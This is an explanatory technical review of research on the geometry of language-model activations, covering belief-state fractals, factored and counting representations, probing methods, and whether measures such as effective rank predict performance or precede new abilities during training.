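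Suppose a process has states A, B and C. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.8 or moves to either other state with probability 0.1. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.8, or either other letter with probability 0.1. Before any letter appears, each state has a probability of one-third. After the letter "a", the belief is 0.8 for A and 0.1 for each of the others. If the next letter is "b", the update goes as follows:

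| Step | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after "a" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Allow for a hidden move | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Multiply by the chance of emitting "b" | 0.066 | 0.136 | 0.017 | 0.219 |
| Divide by the sum | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 1 |

The 0.66, for example, is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1. The general rule is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

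where $\eta$ is the old belief, the matrix $T^{(x)}$ combines the hidden move with the chance of emitting token $x$, and the denominator is the sum. Order matters: "ba" would give 0.62 for A and 0.30 for B.

Three probabilities that sum to 1 define a point in a triangle with one corner per state, so every possible text has its own point. For a three-state process named Mess3, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Predicting that this fractal appears in the activations is demanding, because a string like "ABABCAB" looks nothing like a fractal.

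To test it, researchers run many texts through a trained model, record an activation $h_i$ for each, and calculate the correct belief $\eta_i$ by hand or by computer. They then find the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \|W h_i + c - \eta_i\|^2$$

and plot $Wh_i + c$ for texts they did not use in the fit. A linear map can rotate, stretch or flatten the cloud but not bend it, so the fractal can appear only if it is already there, perhaps spread over many coordinates. In 2024 Shai, Marzen and colleagues found the predicted fractal in small transformers in this way. The test needs unseen texts because a map with 64 adjustable numbers per output can fit a small sample of anything. It also needs an untrained model for comparison.

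Simplex later predicted an intermediate shape too. Belief updating goes one token at a time, but attention processes all earlier tokens at once and can only add up their separate contributions. The team calculated which beliefs attention could produce under this restriction. After the first attention layer, the activations roughly formed the predicted shape, a distorted version of the fractal, and the full fractal appeared after the feedforward network. The plots used only the principal directions and were not fitted to the predicted beliefs, so overfitting cannot explain the match.

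Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a related structure in Llama-3.2-1B, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions matched that distribution. As the distribution's mean went from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a smooth curve. When the mean switched from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predicted mean adapted quickly, but its predicted spread grew and took about 300 tokens to settle. A classifier that could tell a mean of 300 from 350 worked less well further along the curve, so no single direction stored the mean.

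In these examples, the model's output probabilities also reveal the same beliefs. In the three-state process above, the next-letter probabilities determine the belief exactly, so a model that predicts well contains the belief in some form. To find an ability in the activations that behaviour does not reveal, a researcher would need a process where two texts have the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for later tokens.

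### Several processes in separate subspaces

Text involves several things at once, such as a character's mood, the place and the grammar of the sentence. Suppose a model tracks two parts, each in state A or B. A joint code stores the probability of each combination (AA, AB, BA and BB), which takes three numbers because the four probabilities sum to 1. A factored code stores only the probability that each part is in state A, which takes two. If the parts are independent, the factored code loses nothing, because multiplying the parts' probabilities gives the probability of any combination. If the parts are always in the same state, and A and B are equally likely, the factored code stores 0.5 twice and loses the fact that they match.

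The saving grows quickly with the number of parts. For $N$ parts whose states need $d_1, \dots, d_N$ numbers, the two codes use

$$\text{joint: } \prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{factored: } \sum_{n=1}^{N} (d_n - 1)$$

Five three-state parts therefore need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions in a joint code and 5 × 2 = 10 in a factored one. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on five such parts. Three were Mess3 processes. The other two, called Bloch Walks, have states made of three numbers that are not probabilities of hidden states, but they need the same number of dimensions. Each combination of the five outputs became one of 432 tokens, and nothing about an individual token indicated that it had parts.

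The activations needed about 100 dimensions to reach 95 per cent of their variance before training and 11 after it. A joint code would spread its variance unevenly and reach 95 per cent in 135 dimensions, so the fair comparison is with 10 and 135 rather than 10 and 242. The main model was only 120 dimensions wide and could not have held the joint code. Models 480 dimensions wide had room for it and gave qualitatively similar results, so they are better evidence.

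Shai and colleagues also tested whether each part had its own subspace. They held four parts fixed, varied the fifth, and recorded which directions the activations moved in. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and the combined subspace had 12, so the five shared few directions. Before training, they overlapped heavily.

In another experiment, the team replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the beliefs about different parts depend on each other, so a factored code loses information. At every noise level the models still compressed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, and at higher noise levels they later expanded and predicted better. Because prediction improved both when dimension fell and when it rose, a researcher who tracked only effective rank, without knowing the process, could not have told which change to expect.

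### The curve that counts characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and compare the total with the line width. Its activations represent this character count as a position along a curve that lies within a few dimensions.

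The counts lie on a curve rather than a straight line because the task requires the model to compare them, and attention compares vectors by their dot product. On a line starting at zero, 40 would have a dot product of 1,600 with itself but 3,200 with 80, so the best match for 40 would be the largest number available. On a curve whose points are all equally far from the centre, each count matches itself best. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads twist the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line. The model then places its estimates in perpendicular directions, so that a flat boundary separates breaking the line from continuing it. The researchers also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

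Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* found that the curve forms in small transformers trained on synthetic text as they begin to predict line breaks accurately. The curve can also be studied without access to a commercial model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) examines four open models, the smallest of which is Pythia-410m.

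The curve does not appear in every task that involves order. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examines bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. It reports one-dimensional curves where the model could compute the quantity from the token's identity. Where the model had to combine information from several positions or extract a meaning, the activations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Character counting doesn't fit this pattern well, since it requires adding up many tokens and still produces a curve. A missing curve also does not show that a model can't do the task.

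Finding the shape for one ordered concept may not help find the shape for another. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that a tiny transformer trained on comparisons between items arranged them along a line by rank. In a large pretrained model, words for size, from "tiny" to "enormous", formed the clearest order. But each ordered concept had its own subspace, and there was no general direction for "more".

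### Finding subspaces without labels

Researchers had to know what they were looking for to find all these shapes. Huang and Hahn propose a method, neighbour distance minimisation, for when researchers don't know. It searches for a way to rotate the activations and split the coordinates into blocks so that every point has another point close by within each block.

Two yes-or-no properties could produce the four activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If each coordinate is its own block, every value in a block appears twice, so the average distance to the nearest neighbour is zero. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees changes the values in each coordinate to 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which raises the average distance to 0.71 per block. The original axes are therefore the right ones. The covariance matrix cannot identify them, because the variance is the same in every direction.

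For a real model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Multiply every activation by a rotation matrix $R$ and divide the new coordinates into many small blocks of equal size.
2. In each block, find every activation's nearest neighbour using only that block's coordinates.
3. Adjust $R$ to reduce the average of these distances.
4. At regular intervals, estimate how much information each pair of blocks shares, and merge any pair above a threshold. Stop when no pair exceeds it.

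The method recovered both groups almost perfectly on the network with 40 features in two groups. To test it on GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information, such as the identity of the previous token, whose role in the model was known from earlier research. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a different prompt and measured the change in the output. If a subspace holds the information, it should account for nearly all the change. The method averaged 0.71 on a scale where 0 means the change is spread evenly across subspaces and 1 means it is concentrated entirely in one. A random rotation averaged 0.21, principal directions at best 0.38, and groups of sparse autoencoder features 0.56. However, the autoencoder groups did better on two of the five tests before corrections for the size and variance of the subspaces.

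The method doesn't label the blocks it produces, so someone still has to find out what each one contains. To compare small models trained from different seeds, researchers could use it to find candidate subspaces in the models that can do a task, then look for those subspaces in the models that cannot.

### Comparing candidate shapes

When each example has a numerical label, researchers can compare possible shapes directly. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, studied sentences about dates, times and durations. The method starts by converting each candidate shape into a rule for how far apart two examples should be. If $\delta$ is the difference between two dates on a scale from 0 (1 January) to 1 (31 December), the rules include:

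| Shape | Ideal distance | 1 January to 1 July | 1 January to 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | $\delta$ | about 0.5 | 1 |
| Circle | $2\sin(\pi \min(\delta, 1-\delta))$ | about 2 | 0 |
| Clusters | 0 if the labels match, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 |

For each rule, a fitting procedure searches for the linear projection $W$ of the activations, into three dimensions in this case, whose squared distances come closest to the squares of the ideal distances $d_{ij}$. Researchers then calculate the stress on examples they kept out of the fit:

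$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W x_i - W x_j\| - d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

A stress of zero is a perfect match, and the method selects the shape with the lowest stress. Randomly assigned labels gave much higher stress, which indicates that the method does not simply find whatever shape it tests for. But different shapes often had such similar scores that the team had to resample the data hundreds of times to choose between them, and the method can only select shapes that are on the list.

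In the models' activations, the dates generally formed a circle when the question was who did something first, but clusters by season when it was who was born in spring. Because the shape depended on the question, a probe could miss it if used on a prompt with a different question.

These results also show that a clear shape proves little about capability. A better fit, measured by stress, correlated with correct answers (rank correlation 0.51), but only among the three Llama models that beat chance. Qwen2.5-3B did not beat chance, yet its season clusters fitted better than those of any Llama model. It scored 8.5 on the logarithmic scale that Tiblias and colleagues use, where higher is better, while the Llama models scored between 6.0 and 7.0. Qwen's activations contained well-organized information about the seasons, but the model did not use it to answer correctly. Better elicitation might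 have revealed a hidden ability, but the study did not test this.

### Truth and what a small model knows

In his study of true and false statements, Vicidomini also asked how many dimensions information about truth takes up. For each pair of sentences, he subtracted the false one's activation from the true one's, then found the direction along which these differences were largest. He compared how well this direction and a full probe separated true statements from false ones. If the full probe does much better, other directions also carry information about truth.

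His claim is that the gap grows as knowledge shrinks. If a model knows a set of facts, one direction should be nearly enough. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap was 0.051 on 45 pairs of well-known facts and 0.062 on 250 more obscure ones, a very small difference to build on. Mixing two datasets raised it to 0.203, which he attributes to variety in the material. The comparison across models is more useful. It lists the share of facts each model could complete and the scores on the same 250 pairs, where 0.5 is chance:

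| Model | Facts completed | Single direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |
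| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |

Vicidomini writes that the gap decreases with knowledge within each family. The Llama pair fits, but in the two smallest Qwen models and the two Granite models, the gap is larger in the model that knows more. Instruction tuning almost eliminated the gap in Gemma, although the tuned model completed slightly fewer facts. The table does not support a law linking dimension to knowledge.

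The single direction's score is a better indicator. It rises with the share of facts completed in the Qwen, Llama and Granite rows, but not in Gemma. It is not reliable for comparing models across families, since the smallest Qwen model scores higher than Llama-3.2-1B but completes fewer facts.

A direction that separates true from false statements well in one kind of sentence may not represent truth in general. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it got nearly all the negated statements backwards. A second direction, which represents whether a sentence is negated, accounted for the reversal.

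### Could word statistics alone produce these shapes?

A loop of months might reflect only which words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, using word embeddings, a much simpler kind of model that learns one vector per word from counts of neighbouring words. Such a model has no layers and cannot answer questions, but when it is trained on Wikipedia, its vectors for the months also form a circle and those for historical years lie along a curve.

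Four seasons are enough to show why. Let each entry in a table measure how much more often than chance two seasons occur together, and suppose this depends only on how far apart they are in the year:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue belongs to the eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1), which centring removes. The next two eigenvalues are both 0.8, with eigenvectors (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Using these as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove that any evenly spaced cycle with this kind of symmetry also forms a circle. Slow waves produce the circle, and faster ones add ripples like those researchers have seen in the activations of large models.

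The circle remained even after the team deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia counts, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season. This is strong evidence that a loop of months can exist without any ability to calculate with months. However, the theory applies to word embeddings, and the team notes that large models also adapt to context. In prompts that made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer.

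Word statistics do not explain every shape. In the full table for addition modulo 113, every number occurs equally often with every other number and with every answer, so counts of pairs do not reveal the rule. Only triples of two inputs and their answer do, so the circles there must come from learning the task. Mess3 has only three tokens, so word statistics could account for three points but not a fractal. They also cannot account for a character count, because it is a running total that differs between two occurrences of the same word.

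This suggests a control that takes little compute and applies to any claim about shape in a small model. Researchers can train word embeddings on the same text, then look for the shape in those embeddings and in the model's own token vectors before the first layer. A shape that already exists in either place is weak evidence of an ability.

### How much better is a specific shape than a general number?

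A match between activations and a predicted shape is evidence of an ability to the extent that a model without the ability would be unlikely to produce it. The belief fractal and the circles of modular addition are therefore good evidence, while the loop of months is poor evidence. Effective rank is usually poor evidence too, because models reach the same value for many reasons, but it can be good evidence when theory predicts a specific value in advance. Finding eleven dimensions would mean little in a model trained on stories, but it was strong evidence in the experiment with five processes because one code would use 10 dimensions and the other 135.

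Testing for a capability by looking for a specific shape can still give false positives and false negatives. The Qwen model's activations formed season clusters, but the model could not answer the question, at least with the prompts used. False negatives occur when researchers predict the wrong shape. For example, Simplex trained networks on data that a small quantum-like system can generate but no finite hidden Markov process can. The activations matched the quantum-like states, so a search for ordinary belief states would have missed them.

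Some shapes are also too common to distinguish between models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care* reports that different families of large models represent numbers with nearly equivalent waves. The quality of the waves might still distinguish these models, since strengthening the waves could reduce arithmetic errors.

Showing that the ability disappears when the subspace is disrupted would be stronger evidence. The larger obstacle is that researchers can derive the expected shape for only a few tasks, nearly all artificial. Nobody has worked out what shape a model's activations should have if it can keep a children's story consistent, so for such abilities a general numerical measure of geometry may be the only one available.

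## Comparing finished models: does geometry predict performance?

Anyone can compute a general measure such as effective rank for any model, without knowing in advance what shape to expect. The simplest way to test whether the measure is useful is to compute it for a set of finished models and see whether it rises or falls with their scores. Several studies report strong correlations. But finished models usually differ in size, training data and training settings at once, and each of these can change both the geometry and the score.

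### How to tell whether a measure adds anything

Most studies start by correlating geometry with performance across models. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models on each measure. It is also called rank correlation, but this "rank" is unrelated to effective rank.

Suppose three small models have effective ranks of 30, 32 and 34 and prediction losses of 3.1, 3.0 and 3.1. Three larger models have ranks of 90, 92 and 94 and losses of 2.1, 2.0 and 2.1. Pearson's correlation between rank and loss is −0.99 across all six models, but it falls to exactly zero when each size group's average rank and loss are subtracted from its models' values. Here, effective rank only distinguishes large models from small ones, which the parameter count already does.

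Researchers therefore have to adjust for what they already know about each model, such as its size, the amount of training text, the training settings and, if they want to predict a task score, the loss. A partial correlation does this by predicting both the geometric measure and the score from the known quantities, then correlating the two sets of errors. This correlation can be statistically significant even if the measure improves predictions very little, so a more practical test is to add the measure to a formula that already uses the known quantities and check whether the formula predicts better on models that weren't used to fit it.

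### The strongest case comes from image models

Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, compared 33 vision models trained without labels, including some trained to match images with captions. None was a text-only language model. For each model, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of its activations and trained a linear classifier on the same activations to recognise images. On four image collections, models with a lower dimension tended to be more accurate (Spearman correlation of about −0.8). The dimension measured on one collection also predicted accuracy on others. For a 24-million-parameter model, estimating the dimension took about 2 minutes and training the classifier took 64.

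Their estimator uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight links that connects all the points. In $d$ dimensions, the total length of the tree grows with the number of points $n$ as

$$L(n) \propto n^{(d-1)/d}$$

Adding points along a wire barely changes the length $L$, because they fall between existing ones, while on a flat surface four times as many points double it. If $m$ is the slope of $\log L$ against $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of points, the dimension is $1/(1-m)$. Unlike TwoNN, this method gives the right answer for points spaced evenly along a curve, where each point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away and TwoNN's estimate goes to infinity. But in higher dimensions the estimate becomes very sensitive to the slope. Raising $m$ from 0.95 to 0.96 raises it from 20 to 25.

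There is also a theoretical reason to expect low dimension to help. For a classifier that fits $N$ training examples perfectly, the error on new examples should shrink roughly as $N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension. With a million examples, this factor is 0.25 in ten dimensions and 0.50 in twenty. Mordacq and colleagues caution that the formula is only a bound, so two models with the same dimension can differ in accuracy. The formula also assumes a perfect fit to the training data, which language models cannot achieve on their training text.

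The −0.8 makes no adjustment for size, and the models ranged from about 20 million to a billion parameters. A second experiment is more convincing because it kept the architecture fixed. For each of three training methods, the team trained versions of one model with different settings and let each geometric measure choose a version. The table shows the chosen model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection:

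| Selection rule | VICReg | DINO | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest intrinsic dimension | 65.5% | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| Highest effective rank (RankMe) | 69.1% | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Spectral decay (αReQ) | 53.5% | 58.6% | 49.0% |
| Worst and best versions available | 37.5–69.1% | 48.4–69.1% | 49.0–66.5% |

The model with the lowest intrinsic dimension was never more than four points below the best available model. Choosing the highest effective rank identified the best VICReg model, but VICReg's training objective already rewards activations that spread over many directions, so effective rank partly measures what the model was trained to do. One rule favors a low intrinsic dimension and the other a high effective rank, but activations can have both if they lie on a strongly curved shape, such as a helix.

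These results make it plausible that geometry could rank language models, but they do not establish it. The vision models had to produce activations that a linear classifier could use, whereas a language model has to assign probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens.

### A correlation of 0.69 that does not involve accuracy

The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker than it looks. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied 15 of them, with 125 million to about 3 billion parameters, on 2,000 news articles covering four topics. The abstract reports that a measure called compression correlates with "representation quality" at 0.69, while model size, meaning the width of the network, correlates at only 0.07. Yadav did not measure classification accuracy for these models, so "representation quality" does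 not mean accuracy at sorting the articles by topic.

Representation quality here is the participation ratio of the last layer's activations, $D_{\text{last}}$. Compression is

$$\mathcal{C} = \log \frac{D_{\text{last}}}{D_{\text{first}}}$$

Compression is calculated from $D_{\text{last}}$, so the two are correlated by construction. If the logarithms of $D_{\text{first}}$ and $D_{\text{last}}$ were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, compression would still correlate with $\log D_{\text{last}}$ at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The reported correlation of 0.69 is therefore about what this overlap alone would produce. The 0.69 is also doubtful, because the values in Yadav's own table give about 0.93.

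Yadav did measure accuracy for other models. Among eight text encoders (models such as BERT, which read a whole sentence at once) fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative, those with a lower participation ratio tended to be more accurate. The correlation was −0.96, or −0.90 after adjusting for parameter count. Among 52 image classifiers, the correlation was positive, at +0.50 before the adjustment and +0.67 after it.

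The number of classes could explain the reversal. A model that separates two classes perfectly can put all its activations near two points, which lie on a single line, so its participation ratio approaches 1. The most accurate encoder had a ratio of 1.27. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the class centres need many directions to stay apart. The reversal makes the measure hard to use on an unfamiliar task, since a researcher would need to know whether a high or low ratio is better before looking at the scores. Eight models is a very small sample, and Yadav measured them after fine-tuning, when the activations reflect the task each model had just learned.

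### Adding geometry to loss

Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, asked whether geometry improves on loss as a predictor of task scores. They compared ordinary training with five "low-rank" methods, which save memory by restricting the weights or their updates to fewer directions. They trained one model with each of the six methods at 60, 130 and 350 million parameters, and kept five checkpoints from each of the 18 runs, for 90 data points. They fitted a formula to predict each checkpoint's average score on 11 tasks, then tested it on a model size or training method left out of the fit.

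| Predictor | Correlation, size left out | Correlation, method left out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Eight geometric measures alone | 0.498 | 0.431 |
| Loss and geometry together | 0.913 | 0.895 |

Geometry was a much weaker predictor of performance than loss, but it seemed to add a little. There is room to improve on loss, because the training method with the lowest loss at every size was not the best in several categories of task.

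Only two of the eight geometric measures use activations. Both measure how far a model's activations differ from those of the conventionally trained model of the same size, so computing them requires that second model. The other six describe the weights, the changes in the weights, or how the loss varies between checkpoints.

The improvement may also be smaller than it appears. Shivagunde and colleagues chose the eight measures because each correlated with task scores in the same direction at all three sizes, so the size they later left out had already influenced the choice. The 90 checkpoints are also not independent. The distance from the reference model tends to grow during training and the barrier between successive checkpoints tends to shrink, so both partly reflect how long a model has trained. Each method was run only once at each size, so its effect cannot be separated from that of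 the random seed.

### Small models that get worse late in training

The most specific claim that poor geometry harms a language model concerns saturation, a decline in small models' performance late in training. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports that in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, loss on the training data fell for most of training and then rose. Pythia-160M answered 79.6 per cent of a set of science questions correctly at its best checkpoint and 73.4 per cent at the end of training.

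Godey and colleagues trace the problem to the unembedding matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for every token. In a narrow model, this matrix limits the possible predictions. Suppose the activation is a single number $h$ and three tokens have weights of 1, 2 and 3. Their scores are $h$, $2h$ and $3h$. The third token scores highest when $h$ is positive and the first when $h$ is negative, so the second can never be the model's top choice. Greater width removes many of these restrictions, but a small model may still have only 512 dimensions for 50,000 tokens.

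To measure how much a limited-rank output layer harms predictions, the team kept several larger models fixed and trained new output layers of limited rank on their activations. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, regardless of model size. This is good evidence that a narrow output layer can limit a model's performance even when its activations contain better information.

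A model's width does not explain why performance would fall partway through training, since the width stays the same throughout. To explain the drop, the team looked at the singular values of the unembedding matrix. In the small models, these values became more equal during training and then changed abruptly, leaving one much larger than the rest. Loss rose at about the same time, and the last layer's activations began to point in similar directions. The singular values did not collapse this way in the larger models. The timing suggests that the collapse and the rise in loss are connected, but all the models came from one family, and some other fault in training could have damaged both the matrix and the predictions.

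### 108 models with different training settings

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested this idea by training their own models. They copied the configuration of Pythia-14M, except that attention and the feedforward network ran one after the other, as in OLMo (another open family of models), instead of side by side. Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix dropped sharply. Neither happened in the modified model. When they trained it on less text with smaller batches, its effective rank fell much lower, but gradually, and its loss still did not rise.

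Low rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues also conclude that it is not necessary, but they give no example of a model that saturated without a collapse in rank. The low-rank OLMo run was trained on only 8 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so it may not have reached the stage at which Pythia failed. An abrupt collapse could still be a warning sign, even if low rank alone is not. These runs also do not contradict the finding that a narrow output layer limits performance.

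The main experiment covers 108 models of six sizes, with 4 to 75 million parameters (excluding embeddings) and widths of 64 to 768 dimensions. At each size, the team varied one training setting at a time: the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update), the weight decay, the learning rate (the size of each update), how far the learning rate falls by the end of training, and the amount of training text. Their list repeats the same baseline in all five groups, so there seem to be 84 distinct configurations.

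The main measure is the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, calculated from its singular values and expressed as a percentage of the maximum possible rank. It describes the model's weights, not its activations. Models with higher rank generally had lower loss (Spearman correlation −0.70), but models with nearly equal loss could have very different ranks. Rank ranged from 40 to 80 per cent among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10 to 80 per cent among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss near 6.5.

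The reason is that training settings change rank and loss in different ways:

| Change in training | Effect on unembedding rank | Effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | improves, then worsens |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | worsens in the smallest models, can improve in larger ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of near zero | rises | worsens |
| Higher learning rate | changes little | improves in smaller models, worsens in larger ones |
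| More training text | rises | improves |

The correlation depends on which of these changes a collection of models contains. High rank tends to accompany better performance when the models differ mainly in the amount of training text, but worse performance when they differ mainly in how far the learning rate fell. The last row doesn't isolate the effect of more text, because those runs also used larger batches, which raise the rank by themselves.

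Within each size, the correlation between rank and loss was between −0.61 and −0.71, so size was not its main source. Adjusting for the training settings reduced the correlation to near zero at 4 and 8 million parameters, about −0.24 at the next three sizes, and −0.48 at 75 million. The study marks only the last as significant. With 18 models and up to five settings to adjust for, the usual formula gives a p-value of about 0.09, so even that result is uncertain. The apparent strengthening with size is worth testing on more models.

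Some 4-million-parameter models trained with weak weight decay had good loss but extremely low rank. They performed much worse after quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. Rank can therefore help distinguish models that predict equally well but differ in robustness, though this pattern was less consistent in the larger models.

### What the same models show about activations

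The appendix repeats the analysis for the activations of the last token in the final layer. The effective rank of the activations varied less between models than that of the unembedding matrix, and its raw correlation with loss was just as strong but in the opposite direction. In the table, a negative correlation means that models with higher rank had lower loss:

| Adjustment | Unembedding rank and loss | Activation rank and loss |
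|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | +0.77 |
| Size and amount of text, by linear regression | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Size and amount of text, by a scaling law | −0.72 | +0.73 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

The +0.77 correlation with loss is more likely to arise because this rank, too, is a percentage of the maximum than because spreading activations over more directions makes a model worse. Wider models predict better, and if they use a smaller share of their dimensions, a high percentage will go with high loss even when the better models use more directions. A simple linear adjustment for size and text removed the correlation entirely.

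The scaling-law adjustment is the exception. It uses a standard curve to predict loss from model size and training text, then correlates rank with the prediction errors. For both kinds of rank, the correlation is almost the same as with no adjustment, which suggests that the curve removed little of the effect of size in these very small models. When Kulkarni and colleagues added activation rank to a formula that already used size, compute and text, the formula explained only 0.9 percentage points more of the variation in loss between models. Adding unembedding rank made the formula slightly worse.

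The results for fine-tuning are more mixed. After adjusting for training settings, models with higher activation rank had a lower loss once fine-tuned on mathematical text (partial correlation −0.31). For Python code, the relation was in the same direction and significant in a different kind of regression, where activation rank accounted for 7 percentage points more of the variation. This is the study's best sign that activations contain information about what a model can learn. But the appendix tests five geometric measures against many outcomes, so a few significant results could easily arise by chance. The fine-tuning was also extensive enough to teach new material, so the results do not show that the models already had a hidden ability.

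The study is strong evidence against using final-layer effective rank to rank small models by loss. It provides less evidence about other layers, where the intrinsic dimension usually peaks, or about particular abilities, since nearly all its outcomes are losses averaged over many kinds of token.

### Which comparisons are fair

The positive and negative results can be reconciled. Geometric measures often correlate with performance because size and training settings affect both. The correlation can be useful within a fixed set of models, such as for choosing between versions of one vision model, but it becomes unreliable for models trained in another way.

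Adjusting for training settings can hide a real effect of rank. If larger batches improve a model by keeping its rank high, for example, adjusting for batch size would hide that effect. A linear adjustment also cannot remove a U-shaped effect like that of batch size, so some of it may remain in the partial correlations. These correlations therefore show that rank adds little information about performance when the training settings are known, but rank may still influence performance.

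Training one configuration from many seeds avoids both problems. The closest example so far is the 21 TinyStories models that differed only in data order, in which some measures of clustering still correlated with loss. None of the studies of effective rank described here included such a comparison. It would need many models, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level with 21 models, and about 0.28 with 50. Kulkarni and colleagues used about 3,000 GPU-hours for their whole suite, or fewer than 30 per model, so training 50 seeds of one typical configuration would take less than half as much.

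Models that differ only in their training data also make a fair comparison. Comparing models of different sizes is harder because the best learning rate and batch size change with size, so no single configuration suits them all equally well. It is safer to test the relation between geometry and performance within each size, then check whether its direction is the same across sizes. Published models from different families make the weakest comparison, since they differ in data, number of training tokens, architecture and settings that their developers may not have documented.

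Pairs of models with equal loss but different geometry would be especially informative about capability. The 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5 include many such pairs. If the models with higher activation rank also did better on a task such as keeping track of a character, or gained more from a few solved examples in the prompt, activation rank would capture differences in capability that loss does not.

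## Following a model through training: does geometry change before ability appears?

In a single training run, the geometry and abilities change while the architecture, size and data source stay fixed, unlike in a comparison of finished models. Following one run also lets researchers directly test the strong hypothesis's prediction that geometry changes before the matching ability shows in the model's answers. Such a geometric change is called a precursor, and its lead time is the number of training steps between it and the ability.

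### Turning two curves into two dates

At every checkpoint, a researcher runs the same prompts, computes the geometric measure at the same layer, and scores the ability. To say whether the measure or the score changed first, the researcher has to pick a single training step at which each curve changed, and the order can depend on the rule used to pick it.

For a geometric measure that falls and then recovers, the natural date is its lowest point. For an ability, one option is the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a threshold and stays there. Another is the moment of fastest improvement, which Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use. If $M(t_i)$ is the score at checkpoint $t_i$, they look for the interval with the largest value of

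$$\frac{M(t_{i+1}) - M(t_i)}{\log t_{i+1} - \log t_i}$$

and date the event to $\sqrt{t_i\, t_{i+1}}$, the interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale. They use logarithms because the gap between their checkpoints roughly doubles each time.

Suppose a run produces these measurements:

| Training step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 30 | 18 | 12 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 5% | 10% | 40% | 65% |

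Effective rank reaches its lowest point at step 4,000. Accuracy rises fastest between steps 2,000 and 4,000, which dates the ability to about step 2,830, before the low point in rank. But if the ability is dated from when accuracy reaches 50 per cent, it appears at step 8,000, which is 4,000 steps after the low point.

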